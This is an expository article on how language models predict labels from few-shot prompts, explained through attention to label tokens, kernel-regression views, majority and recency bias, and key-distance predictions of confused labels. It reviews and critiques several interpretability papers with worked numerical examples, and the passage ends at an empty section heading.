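# Interpreting in-context label prediction through attention and representation geometry

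## Few-shot labelling, attention and principal components

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Labelling short texts is about the simplest case. The prompt below holds four comments on films, each with a label, and a fifth without one:

```
sentence: a warm and very funny film sentiment: positive
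sentence: the plot goes nowhere sentiment: negative
sentence: I would happily watch it again sentiment: positive
sentence: loud, long and badly acted sentiment: negative
sentence: I left before the end sentiment:
```

A capable model will continue with "negative". It computes that word by arithmetic on lists of numbers, which anyone who has the weights can copy out at any stage. Researchers have tried to use these numbers to predict the label before the model gives it, and to explain why it gives that label and not the other, mainly in two ways. They measure the model's attention to the earlier labels, or they plot its internal vectors for those labels on two axes and look at how the positive and negative ones are arranged.

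### The prompt and the model

The layout above comes from Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, who use it for SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, write "Review:" and "Sentiment:" instead and usually give one example per label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, put an arrow between sentence and label, give up to twelve examples, and often use invented words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels. The choice of label matters because training on ordinary text already links a remark like "I left before the end" with the word "negative", so the model may answer correctly with little help from the four examples. Training creates no such link with "foo". The examples still help when the labels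 are ordinary words. Across six datasets, Cho and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, labelled 68.55% of texts correctly with four examples, 17.9 percentage points more than with none.

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, consisting of one input and its label. The fifth is the query. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token for a demonstration's label, such as "positive", is its label token, and the colon just before it is the forerunner token. The query ends with a forerunner token too, and the model makes its prediction there.

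Models of this kind, called transformers, pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, called the hidden state, with hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. Each layer adds its result to this vector instead of replacing it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running sum as a channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last colon into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The label with the higher probability is the prediction.

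Information moves from one token to another only through attention, and only forwards. The hidden state at the second label token can draw on the first two sentences but on nothing later. It holds more than the label word, because label tokens also collect information about the sentence before them. All four label tokens come before the query, so their hidden states are the same whatever the query is. A plot of these states alone therefore cannot show the prediction, which also requires the query's own hidden state, taken at the last colon.

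### One attention head

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Llama 3 70B, the model that Cho and colleagues mostly study, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all. Each head performs a computation from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer.

Take one head at the last colon, where the hidden state is h_q. The head multiplies h_q by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector, q. (The name is unlucky here. "Query" on its own always means the unlabelled sentence.) For every position j up to that point, it multiplies the hidden state h_j by a matrix W_K to get a key vector, k_j, and by a matrix W_V to get a value vector, v_j. The raw match between the colon and position j is the attention logit:

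z_j = q · k_j / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. If those entries are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the two vectors has variance d, so without dividing by √d the logits would tend to grow as d increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large logits would make the gradients used in training almost zero.

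A softmax then turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_j a_j v_j. A final matrix, W_O, maps this sum back to the hidden state's dimension, and the model adds the result to the hidden state at the colon.

Suppose that the two "negative" labels each have a logit of 1, the two "positive" labels 0, and the first token of the prompt 2, with every other position low enough to be negligible. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and the total over the five positions is 14.83. Each "negative" gets a weight of 0.18 and each "positive" 0.07. The first token, which has nothing to do with sentiment, gets 0.50.

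Writing out q and k_j in the formula for the logit gives

z_j = (W_Q h_q) · (W_K h_j) / √d = h_qᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_j / √d

The product in brackets is the head's query-key matrix, which stays the same from prompt to prompt. Multiplying it by a label token's hidden state gives a mapped label representation, a vector whose dot product with the query's hidden state is that label's logit, apart from the constant √d. Cho and colleagues plot these vectors one head at a time.

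Real models rescale each hidden state before the head uses it, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out for simplicity. Many recent models also rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on each token's position in the prompt. Gao and Gao's version of the formula includes this rotation, with a further normalisation for one of their three models. The rotation sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so, strictly, the matrix that connects the last colon to the first label differs from the one that connects it to the fourth label.

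### Keys and values

A head's query and key vectors determine where it attends, and its value vectors determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. They imagine running an attention-only model once, saving all the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens. In the sentiment prompt, a head with 0.37 of its attention on the "negative" labels could therefore raise the score of "negative", lower it, or write something unrelated to either label, and the attention weights alone don't determine which.

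Gao and Gao tested the roles of keys and values separately in models of three to four billion parameters. They mainly used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. They measured its effect on the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. They first swapped the two labels throughout a prompt without changing the sentences, which reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, patching only the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. They then kept the labels fixed and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class. The margin fell by 2.87 nats, and the key vectors at the label tokens in the same layers accounted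 for 2.35 nats of that drop. A replacement sentence of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. A label token therefore seems to hold both the identity of the label, which attention heads read through its value, and the class of the preceding sentence, which they match through its key.

### Induction heads and the attention sink

An induction head finds an earlier match to the current content and copies what followed it. Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe how this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so B's position holds information about the A before it. At the second A, the later head matches against that information and attends to B. In the sentiment prompt, the same "sentiment:" comes before every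 label, so a literal match from the last colon can't distinguish between the four. The task needs a looser match, based on what the hidden state holds about the sentence. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models do match loosely, but their evidence was strong and causal only for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. More recent ablations, which remove a component or connection to see how the output changes, support a role for these heads in few-shot tasks. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance most in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. By Gao and Gao's description, the heads that do the final lookup in their models are induction heads that match on the class of a sentence.

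Because softmax weights must add up to one, a head with nothing to copy must still put its attention somewhere, usually on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such a position an attention sink and showed that its content hardly matters. When they let Llama-2-13B keep only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well reduced it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60. The sum-to-one rule seems to be the cause. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a modified softmax, whose weights may add up to less than one, that cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task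 in which a model must output an average at one trigger token and zero everywhere else. The paper proved that a one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every other position, whereas a form of attention without the sum-to-one rule needs no sink. Sinks also make attention weights harder to interpret. In the made-up example, raising the first token's logit from 2 to 4 increases its weight from 0.50 to 0.88 and reduces the combined weight of the two "negative" labels from 0.37 to 0.09. Each "negative" still gets 2.72 times the weight of each "positive", so a head can clearly favour the right label while copying very little of it.

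### Principal components and AUC-ROC

A hidden state may have thousands of entries, so plotting it on a page means reducing it to two dimensions, usually by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. To calculate them, the vectors are first centred by subtracting their mean from each one. The components are the eigenvectors of the centred vectors' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the variance that its component explains.

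In a two-dimensional example, the "negative" labels have vectors (4, −1) and (5, −2), and the "positive" labels have vectors (7, 2) and (8, 1). Their mean is (6, 0). Centring gives (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose squared entries add up to 20. The first principal component is the direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the centred vectors have coordinates −2.12, −2.12, 2.12 and 2.12. The squares of these coordinates add up to 18, so this component explains 90% of the variance. The second component, (1, −1)/√2, explains the other 10%. Its coordinates are −0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, so it does not separate the labels, since each label has one vector at each value. Without centring, the leading direction would lie almost along the first axis, towards (6, 0), because the raw vectors are all far from the origin on that side.

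Principal component analysis does not use the labels, which only determine how the points are coloured afterwards. A clean split along the first component therefore means that the difference between the labels, or something correlated with it, is among the largest differences in that set of vectors. The 90% is a share of the variation among four vectors, and does not directly measure how much of the model's answer the component accounts for. Two components can also leave out part of the picture. Olsson and colleagues, who used the method to follow models through training, point out that the models also move in directions their two-component plots do not show.

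AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups of cases. Here the score is the attention on a label, and AUC-ROC is the probability that this score is higher in a randomly chosen case where the model gave that label than in a randomly chosen case where it did not. A score unrelated to the outcome gets 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly gets 1. The units of the score do not affect the result.

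### The views at issue

Wang and colleagues hold that attention to the labels reveals the prediction, since in the deeper layers the model tends to give the label that receives more attention. Cho and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which some heads separate the label tokens of the two classes, and the model then copies from the labels that best match the query. A sceptic can accept both observations but object that attention and geometry might each correlate with the answer while something else produces it. On this view, neither counts as evidence about behaviour until someone intervenes on the attention or the geometry and the answer changes as expected. Gao and Gao run such interventions, each with a matched control. The other two groups also intervened, by cutting attention connections and checking the effect on the model's labels, but their attention scores and plots come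 from observing the model without intervention.

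## Reading the predicted label from attention to label words

A head may attend strongly to a token and copy nothing useful from it, so Wang and colleagues did not begin with raw attention weights. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. With A_h,l for the attention matrix of head h in layer l, and L for the loss on the task, the saliency matrix of the layer is

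I_l = | Σ_h A_h,l ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,l |

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The entry I_l(i, j) measures how much the flow of information from token j to token i matters to the answer.

They then averaged these entries over three groups of connections: from earlier text to the label tokens, from the label tokens to the last colon, and between all other pairs of tokens. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on SST-2, TREC (questions sorted by the type of answer they need), AGNews (news articles sorted by topic) and EmoC (dialogues sorted by emotion). They drew 1,000 test inputs, gave one demonstration per class, and averaged over five random seeds.

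In shallow layers, the connections from text to labels were important and those from labels to the last colon were not. In deep layers, which for Wang and colleagues start around the midpoint, the connections from labels to the last colon dominated. They therefore hypothesized that label tokens gather information from the demonstrations in shallow layers, and that the model extracts this information from them in deep layers to form its prediction. They called the label tokens "anchors" for this role and tested the two hypotheses separately.

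### Scoring attention as a classifier

If the second hypothesis is right, attention from the last colon to the label tokens should indicate which label the model predicts. Wang and colleagues summed the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer and took the entries from the last colon to each label token. They treated these values as a classifier's label probabilities and computed the AUC-ROC against the model's predicted label. Because this score doesn't depend on the correct label, a layer can score perfectly even if some of the model's predictions are wrong, as long as its attention matches those predictions.

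They chose AUC-ROC partly because an attention weight might differ from the label's probability by a constant factor, which doesn't affect a ranking, and partly because models often predict one label far more than another. Averaged over the four datasets, the score approached 0.8 in the deep layers of both GPT2-XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. A score of 0.8 means that, given one case where the model predicted a label and one where it didn't, the label received more attention in the first about four times in five. The results were similar with two demonstrations per class, when they added up the attention on labels of the same class.

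AUC-ROC measures how well attention to a label separates cases where the model predicts that label from cases where it doesn't. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model predicts the label with more attention 80% of the time. Suppose "negative" always gets 0.20 of a layer's attention, while "positive" gets 0.10 when the model answers "positive" and 0.08 when it doesn't. Attention to "positive" then has a perfect AUC-ROC of 1, but picking the label with more attention would always give "negative". Predicting the model's answer from attention therefore requires knowing how much attention each label usually gets.

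Wang and colleagues also computed a running total, R, to show where in the model the correlation builds up. For a model with N layers,

R_l = Σ_{i≤l} (AUC_i − 0.5) / Σ_{i≤N} (AUC_i − 0.5)

R_l stays low through the shallow layers and rises mainly in the middle and deep ones. The paper describes it as the proportional contribution of the first l layers to the prediction, which is too strong. R_l shows how the correlation between attention and the prediction is spread over the layers, and a layer could add to that correlation without passing anything to the output. R_l also doesn't show how strong the correlation is. The formula divides by the total, so R_l always reaches 1 at the last layer. For example, a four-layer model with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 has R_l values of 0, 0.14, 0.57 and 1. A model with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.53 has the same values, although its attention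 is almost useless as a predictor.

The most useful repeat of the experiment used LLaMA-33B, with "A" and "B" as labels in place of "positive" and "negative". These letters have no link to sentiment from training, so the model could not get the answer from the review alone and attend to the matching label as a by-product. GPT2-XL and GPT-J did little better than chance with these labels, so Wang and colleagues used the larger model with eight demonstrations per class, which brought its accuracy on SST-2 to 83.0%. Attention in the deep layers again tracked the answer better than attention in the shallow layers.

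This evidence is still correlational. Once the model has computed the query's class at the last colon, that class could influence the attention there and also raise the answer's probability through some other mechanism. Only cutting the connections from the labels to the last colon could rule this out.

### Isolating the labels

To test the first hypothesis, Wang and colleagues isolated the label tokens from the preceding text by setting every attention weight from a label token to earlier tokens to zero in chosen layers. They measured how often the model still gave the same label ("label loyalty") and how far its five most probable next words overlapped with the original five ("word loyalty"). Word loyalty can reveal damage that label loyalty misses. For one news article, the predicted label was "World" with or without isolation, but isolating the labels in the first five layers changed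 the top five predictions from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A".

Isolating the label words in the first five layers markedly changed the output of both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Isolating them in the last five layers, or in a larger number of deep layers, made almost no difference. Isolating random non-label words also had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that the prediction depends on information collected at the label words in early layers. It doesn't test the second hypothesis, because the connections from the labels to the last colon stay open throughout. The null result in deep layers means only that the information has already been collected by then.

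How early they finish seems to depend on the model. Gao and Gao found that in Qwen3-4B, the heads that write a sentence's class into its label token are in layers 10 to 23 of 36. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, they replaced the label tokens' keys and values one band of layers at a time. The effect of changing a sentence's class came through layers 7 to 20, with almost none in the first seven. So "shallow" can't mean the first five layers in general.

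Wang and colleagues also tested this point by compressing the demonstrations. They computed the hidden states at the label tokens and at formatting words such as "Sentiment:" in advance, and gave the model these in place of the full demonstrations. GPT-J kept its original answer for 89.06% of inputs, and its accuracy fell only from 56.82% to 55.59%. When they replaced the label tokens with an equal number of random other words, it kept its answer for 49.03% of inputs, or 71.10% with the best of twenty random choices. When they supplied the labels and formatting as plain text, without the stored states, it kept its answer for 53.45%. With the stored label states, GPT2-XL kept its answer for only 79.47% of inputs and lost almost seven points of accuracy. Most of what these models use from a demonstration thus appears to be available at its label and formatting tokens. The formatting is necessary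 because without it the models favoured common words like "the" over any label.

### Re-weighting the anchors

The third piece of evidence starts from some algebra. Let A_i be a head's attention from the last colon to label i, and k_i that label's key vector. In the ratio of two attention weights the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

log (A_i / A_C) = q · (k_i − k_C) / √d

where q is the query vector and C is the last of the labels. If attention to a label stands in for its probability, this has the form of logistic regression, a standard classifier, with q as the input and the difference between the keys as the coefficients. (It also implies that labels with similar keys should be easy to confuse, which Wang and colleagues checked separately.) Ordinary logistic regression has an intercept as well, a constant that favours or disfavours a class whatever the input. They added one by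 multiplying A_i by exp(β_i), with a separate β_i for every label in every head, and trained these numbers on four extra labelled examples per class while leaving the model's own weights alone.

They compared this with ordinary prompting, both with the original single demonstration per class and with the extra examples added to the prompt. The figures are percentage accuracies for GPT2-XL.

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
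|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five per class (three for AGNews) | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One per class, re-weighted | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

The gain is large, and since only the attention to label tokens changed, that attention must have some influence on the answer. But the β_i are trained on correct labels, so the result shows that adjusting the model's attention can improve it, not that the unadjusted model's answer can be read from its attention. Wang and colleagues did not train the same number of multipliers on other tokens, or a simple correction to the output probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the gain is specific to labels. Most of the gain comes from SST-2 and EmoC. On EmoC, which has four classes, the model began well below the 25% expected from random guessing. This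 suggests a strong standing preference for the wrong labels, which an intercept is well suited to correct.

### Attention as kernel regression

Wang and colleagues showed that the model's attention to label words correlates with the label it predicts. Two other groups have proposed that this happens because the model takes a vote among the demonstrations, weighting each label by how similar its sentence is to the query.

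Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, put this in terms of an old statistical method. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input x by averaging the known outputs y_i, with more weight on inputs that resemble x:

ŷ = Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i) / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K measures the resemblance. Each y_i is a vector with a 1 for the demonstration's label and 0 for every other label, so each entry of ŷ is that label's share of the total kernel weight. The softmax in an attention head has the same form, with exp(q · k_i / √d) as the kernel and the value vectors as the outputs. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) identifies this as Nadaraya–Watson estimation and adds that the kernel structure emerges implicitly, rather than by design, in the language models Han and colleagues studied.

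In the made-up head from the film-review prompt, the two "negative" labels had exponentials of 2.72 each and the two "positive" labels had exponentials of 1 each. The vote is 5.44 to 2, or 73% for "negative". The attention sink, which received half the head's attention, is excluded because the sum includes only demonstrations.

Han and colleagues also proved that the prediction of an ideal Bayesian reasoner gets close to a kernel regression over the demonstrations as their number n grows. The proof assumes that a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each task, generates the training text. (A hidden Markov model produces words from a chain of unseen states.) It also assumes that delimiters clearly mark where a new example begins, and that tasks are easy enough to tell apart. The bound on the gap between the prediction and the regression has one term that shrinks with n and one that doesn't.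 The second term depends on how far the task differs from the training text as a whole. The theorem applies to a trained transformer only if the transformer approximates the ideal reasoner. Han and colleagues call the match between their kernel and attention a loose analogy.

Their experiments bear more directly on real models. For each attention head in GPT-J, they weighted each demonstration by the head's highest attention anywhere in its sentence or label, then predicted the label with the largest total weight. On SST-2, the best of the model's 448 heads reproduced 89.2% of the model's predictions and gave the correct label 86.4% of the time.

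The head could agree with the model on 89.2% of reviews partly because both are usually right. Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.6% for GPT-J. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the head's, the two would agree on about 79% of reviews: 77.4% where both are right and 1.4% where both are wrong. (Another of their tables lists GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 as 80.5%, which would lower the expected agreement to 72%.) So the head seems to share many of the model's mistakes, though some reviews are presumably hard for any method, and picking the best of 448 heads inflates the agreement. The head that did best on average over six tasks reproduced 82% of the model's predictions on SST-2 but only 62% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

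Han and colleagues also checked what the vectors at the label tokens contain. Using simple linear fits, they could recover the demonstration's label from the value vectors and what the model would predict after reading only the demonstration's sentence from the key vectors. Both fits worked best at or near the label's position. They admit that their account does not explain why models are sensitive to the order of the examples, since the order does not affect kernel regression. It also does not explain why models often perform well when the demonstrations' labels are random, which should make a vote over those labels unreliable.

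### Two towers

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, reached a similar conclusion by looking for the individual heads responsible. They objected that averaging over all the heads in a layer, as Wang and colleagues did, hides which ones matter. They named the mechanism after search systems in which one network (a "tower") encodes the user's query, another encodes the documents, and a dot product scores each pair. In an attention head, W_Q acts as the tower for the last colon and W_K as the tower for the labels. The value and output matrices then supply the label to copy.

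The idea came from a toy case in GPT2-large, in which "love" and "like" were labeled "bar", "eight" and "two" were labeled "foo", and the model had to label "one". When one attention head's vectors were converted into the closest vocabulary words, the value vectors at the "bar" labels gave words like "BAR" and "Barron". The key vector at the first "bar" gave "kisses", "love" and "happiness", which match the word before the label.

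For the main experiments, they used Llama-7B and GPT-J on five sentence datasets, with two demonstrations each for "foo" and "bar". In each model they selected six heads that raise the probability of "foo" and six that raise that of "bar". Disabling the six heads for the correct label reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on average. In Llama-7B, disabling the six "foo" heads took accuracy to almost zero when "foo" was correct and to 99.2% when "bar" was correct, so the model answered "bar" nearly every time. That is strong evidence that the heads write "foo" into the output, but it doesn't show that they determine the label by comparing sentences.

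Evidence of what determines the prediction comes from exchanging the labels, which changes the correct answer from "foo" to "bar". In Llama-7B, attention to the "foo" labels in the "foo" heads fell by 21.8%, and attention to the "bar" labels in the "bar" heads rose by 91.4%. In GPT-J, the first fell by 43.0% and the second rose by 86.0%. The label information in the value vectors at those positions changed in the opposite direction, so Yu and Ananiadou concluded that attention is the main cause of the change in prediction.

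In their prompts, the two demonstrations with the correct label always came last, just before the query, both before and after the exchange, so a head that simply attended more to recent labels would show the same shift in attention as one that matched sentences by meaning. Gao and Gao avoided this problem by replacing a single sentence without changing the order, and their result also points to matching by class.

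### Majority and recency bias

Language models tend to favour the label that appears most often in the prompt and the label that appears last. Yu and Ananiadou tried to explain both tendencies.

Majority bias follows from a vote. In the made-up head, removing one of the two "negative" demonstrations lowers that label's share of the vote from 73% to 58%, although the other three labels match the query as well as before. To test this, Yu and Ananiadou removed one "foo" demonstration from each prompt. Total attention to "foo" fell in the "foo" heads, and attention to "bar" rose in the "bar" heads. The softmax makes some change like this almost inevitable, so a better test is whether correcting the attention also corrects the answers. When they added output from the rarer label's positions in the twelve heads, the effect of the missing demonstration on accuracy shrank by 29.1% in Llama-7B and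 14.9% in GPT-J, or 22% on average, though in GPT-J the effect grew on one of the five datasets. Most of the bias remained after the correction, so either the correction was too weak or much of the bias arises outside these heads.

Adding labels from a class doesn't always increase the total attention to them. Gao and Gao varied the number of demonstrations per class in twelve-demonstration prompts and found that attention to the labels of the query's class grew with their number. When they lengthened the prompt to eighteen demonstrations, it hardly grew further. One head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so adding labels mostly spread the same attention over more of them.

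*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested the extreme case of label imbalance, in which all eight demonstrations had the same label. When that label was "cat" and the query described a dog, accuracy was 12% or lower in all six models tested, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. A vote among the demonstration labels would produce this result, because "cat" is the only candidate. Labeling just one of the eight demonstrations "dog" raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%. When the labels were five different nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the right answer, which is also consistent with a vote.

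A simple vote explains the model's intermediate layers less well. Liu applied the final output step of Llama-3.2-1B to these layers to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. With eight "cat" labels, layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct answer, "dog", almost 100% of the time, but by layer 14 this had dropped to zero. With balanced labels it also dropped, but only to 49%. Liu points out that the anchor account predicts that the model will promote the labels it has seen, but not that it will first compute the correct answer and then overwrite it.

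Yu and Ananiadou attributed recency bias to the position information in the query and key vectors, which they think increases attention to later labels. When they moved the "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning, attention to them fell. Removing the position term in the twelve heads shifted attention from near labels to far ones, as expected. It reduced the spread in attention across demonstration orders by 40.1% in Llama-7B and 37.7% in GPT-J, but the spread in accuracy by only 23.4% and 10.6%. They suspect that the rest arises in shallow layers, where position also affects what the last colon takes in from earlier text. In the first version of the paper, they instead proposed that each label or final token absorbs a little of the neighbouring demonstration along with its own sentence. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't distinguish between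 them.

Gao and Gao found the same preference for recent labels in the heads that do the lookup in Qwen3-4B, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first label and the last. They also found about two dozen heads that counteract this preference by lowering the probability of whichever label came last. Disabling those heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, and the model then favored the most recent label. With the heads intact and twelve demonstrations in the prompt, the order of the demonstrations had no consistent effect on the answer. Predicting the model's answer from the lookup heads' attention alone would therefore give the last label too much weight.

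## Predicting confused labels from distances between label keys

Two labels with almost the same key get almost the same attention from a head, whatever the query is. If attention to the labels determines the answer, the model should tend to confuse those two labels. Wang and colleagues used this idea to predict which labels GPT2-XL would confuse from its query and key vectors alone.

### From keys to distances

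All the test inputs follow the same demonstrations, so each label's key is fixed and only the query vector changes between inputs. When measuring the distance between two keys, Wang and colleagues gave more weight to the directions in which the query vectors vary most. The unweighted distance would predict confusion poorly, because the keys might differ mainly in a direction along which the query vectors hardly vary.

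They collected the query vectors q_1, …, q_T at the last colon for T inputs and subtracted their mean, q̄, from each one. They then took the first M principal components of the centred vectors, v_1, …, v_M, and the standard deviation σ_m along each one, with M = 10. They projected every label's key k onto these directions and scaled each projection by the matching standard deviation, which gives a new vector with entries

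k̂_m = σ_m (v_m · k)

The predicted score for a pair of labels is the distance between their scaled keys, divided by the largest such distance for any pair:

‖k̂_i − k̂_j‖ / max ‖k̂_s − k̂_t‖

The paper calls this score "Confusion", although 0 stands for the most confusion and 1 for the least. Because of the division, at least one pair always scores 1, even if the model confuses all its labels badly, so the score can only rank pairs within one set of labels.

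### What the distance measures

The distance has a more exact meaning than the paper gives it. Write δ for the difference between two keys, k_i − k_j. For input t, the difference between the two attention logits is

D_t = q_t · δ / √d

Subtracting the average over all inputs leaves (q_t − q̄) · δ / √d. The centred query vectors' coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

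Var(D) = (1/d) Σ_m σ_m² (v_m · δ)²

If the sum runs over every direction, it equals the squared distance between the scaled keys. The distance is therefore √d times the standard deviation, across queries, of the difference between the two labels' attention logits. The factor √d is the same for all pairs and cancels in the division. Stopping at ten directions omits some positive terms, so it can only make a distance smaller. The missing terms should be small because each is weighted by the variance of the queries in that direction. Wang and colleagues also got similar results with M anywhere from 5 to 200.

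In a made-up example, an attention head has query and key vectors with two entries. The query vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The keys are (0, 0) for "Person", (1, 0.2) for "Location" and (0.2, 1) for "Number".

| Pair | Plain distance | Weighted distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and Location | 1.02 | 3.01 | 1.00 |
| Location and Number | 1.13 | 2.53 | 0.84 |
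| Person and Number | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.39 |

The key of "Person" is equally far from the keys of "Location" and "Number" in Euclidean distance. It differs from the key of "Location" by (1, 0.2), mostly along the axis where queries vary a lot, so the distance scaled by query variation is √(3² + 0.2²) = 3.01. It differs from the key of "Number" by (0.2, 1), so the scaled distance is only √(0.6² + 1²) = 1.17. Dividing by √2, since d = 2 here, gives the standard deviations of the logit differences, 2.13 and 0.82. When the logit difference is one standard deviation above its average, the ratio of attention between "Location" and "Person" is 8.4 times its usual value. For "Number" and "Person" the factor is 2.3, so the method predicts that the model will confuse those two labels most.

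The standard deviation doesn't show why the difference varies, though. It covers all the queries, including those that belong to neither class. The gap between "Person" and "Location" could vary a great deal with the length of the question, or with something that only questions about numbers share, and such a head wouldn't help tell people from places. Large swings in relative attention require a large distance, but a large distance doesn't guarantee that the swings favour the correct label. A small distance can also be enough, since a logit difference of only 0.05 would separate the two classes perfectly if it always favoured the correct label and nothing later in the model outweighed it.

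### A constant preference

Subtracting the mean query vector removes any preference that a head has for one label across all queries. Suppose the mean in the example is (5, 0). The logit for "Location" is then on average 5/√2 = 3.54 higher than the logit for "Person", which is 1.66 standard deviations of the difference. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, "Location" gets more attention than "Person" for about 95% of questions. If a sixth of all questions are about people, "Location" must get more attention for most of those too, and a model that followed this head would get them wrong. The method still rates "Person" and "Location" as the pair least likely to be confused, because the distances in the table don't depend on the mean.

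Models do show strong preferences of this kind in their answers. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) asked models to classify the stance of a text from a list of options, without any demonstrations. On one dataset, Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" every time when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither". The preference may also depend on a label's position in the prompt. The lookup heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B favour recent labels, and when each label appears only once, in a fixed order, this becomes a constant preference for the last label. The intercepts in the re-weighting method could correct for such a preference, but it can't be detected from the key distances.

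### The test on TREC

Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL with TREC, because the model confuses some of TREC's question types more than others. They used all 500 test questions and one demonstration for each of the six classes (Abbreviation, Entity, Description, Person, Location and Number), which form 15 pairs.

To measure the actual confusion between two classes, they took the questions whose correct label was one of the two and rescaled the model's probabilities for those labels to sum to one. The AUC-ROC of the rescaled probability shows how well the model separates the two kinds of question. They used this instead of counting wrong answers because a model's label probabilities also depend on the order of the examples and on its bias toward particular label words.

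This choice makes the comparison fairer, since AUC-ROC and key distance both ignore constant preferences. But a model can answer "Description" to every Entity question and still get a perfect AUC-ROC for that pair. So the experiment tests whether key distances predict which classes the model has trouble separating, not which mistakes it makes most often. This is a real limitation for a paper that offers the method as a way to diagnose errors.

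The method correctly identified Description and Entity as the most confused pair. Wang and colleagues also report that it did reasonably well on two other highly confused pairs, Entity and Abbreviation, and Description and Abbreviation. They conclude that the model confuses categories whose label tokens have similar keys.

That conclusion rests on one model, one dataset and two heatmaps compared by eye. The paper reports a high correlation but gives no coefficient. The colours are hard to compare because the predicted scores are rescaled so that the largest is 1, while the real ones would normally lie between 0.5 and 1. The prediction correctly picks the most confused of 15 pairs, but a random guess would do so one time in fifteen. The two other pairs add less evidence than they seem to, because all three involve the same three labels. If the keys for Description and Abbreviation are both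 close to the key for Entity, they can't be far from each other. TREC's test set also has only nine Abbreviation questions, so the real scores for two of the three pairs are rough estimates.

*DirectProbe* (2021) shows one way to quantify such a comparison. It measured distances between clusters of labels in the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and sorted the pairs of labels into three bins by distance. On one task, 97.17% of a separate classifier's errors fell in the bin with the smallest distances, which held 555 of the 1,035 pairs (54%). For TREC, a rank correlation between predicted and real scores would be enough. The 15 pairs aren't independent, since each label appears in five of them, but the six label names can be reassigned in only 720 ways, so it would be easy to check how often a random reassignment gives a correlation at least as high.

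### Which heads supplied the keys

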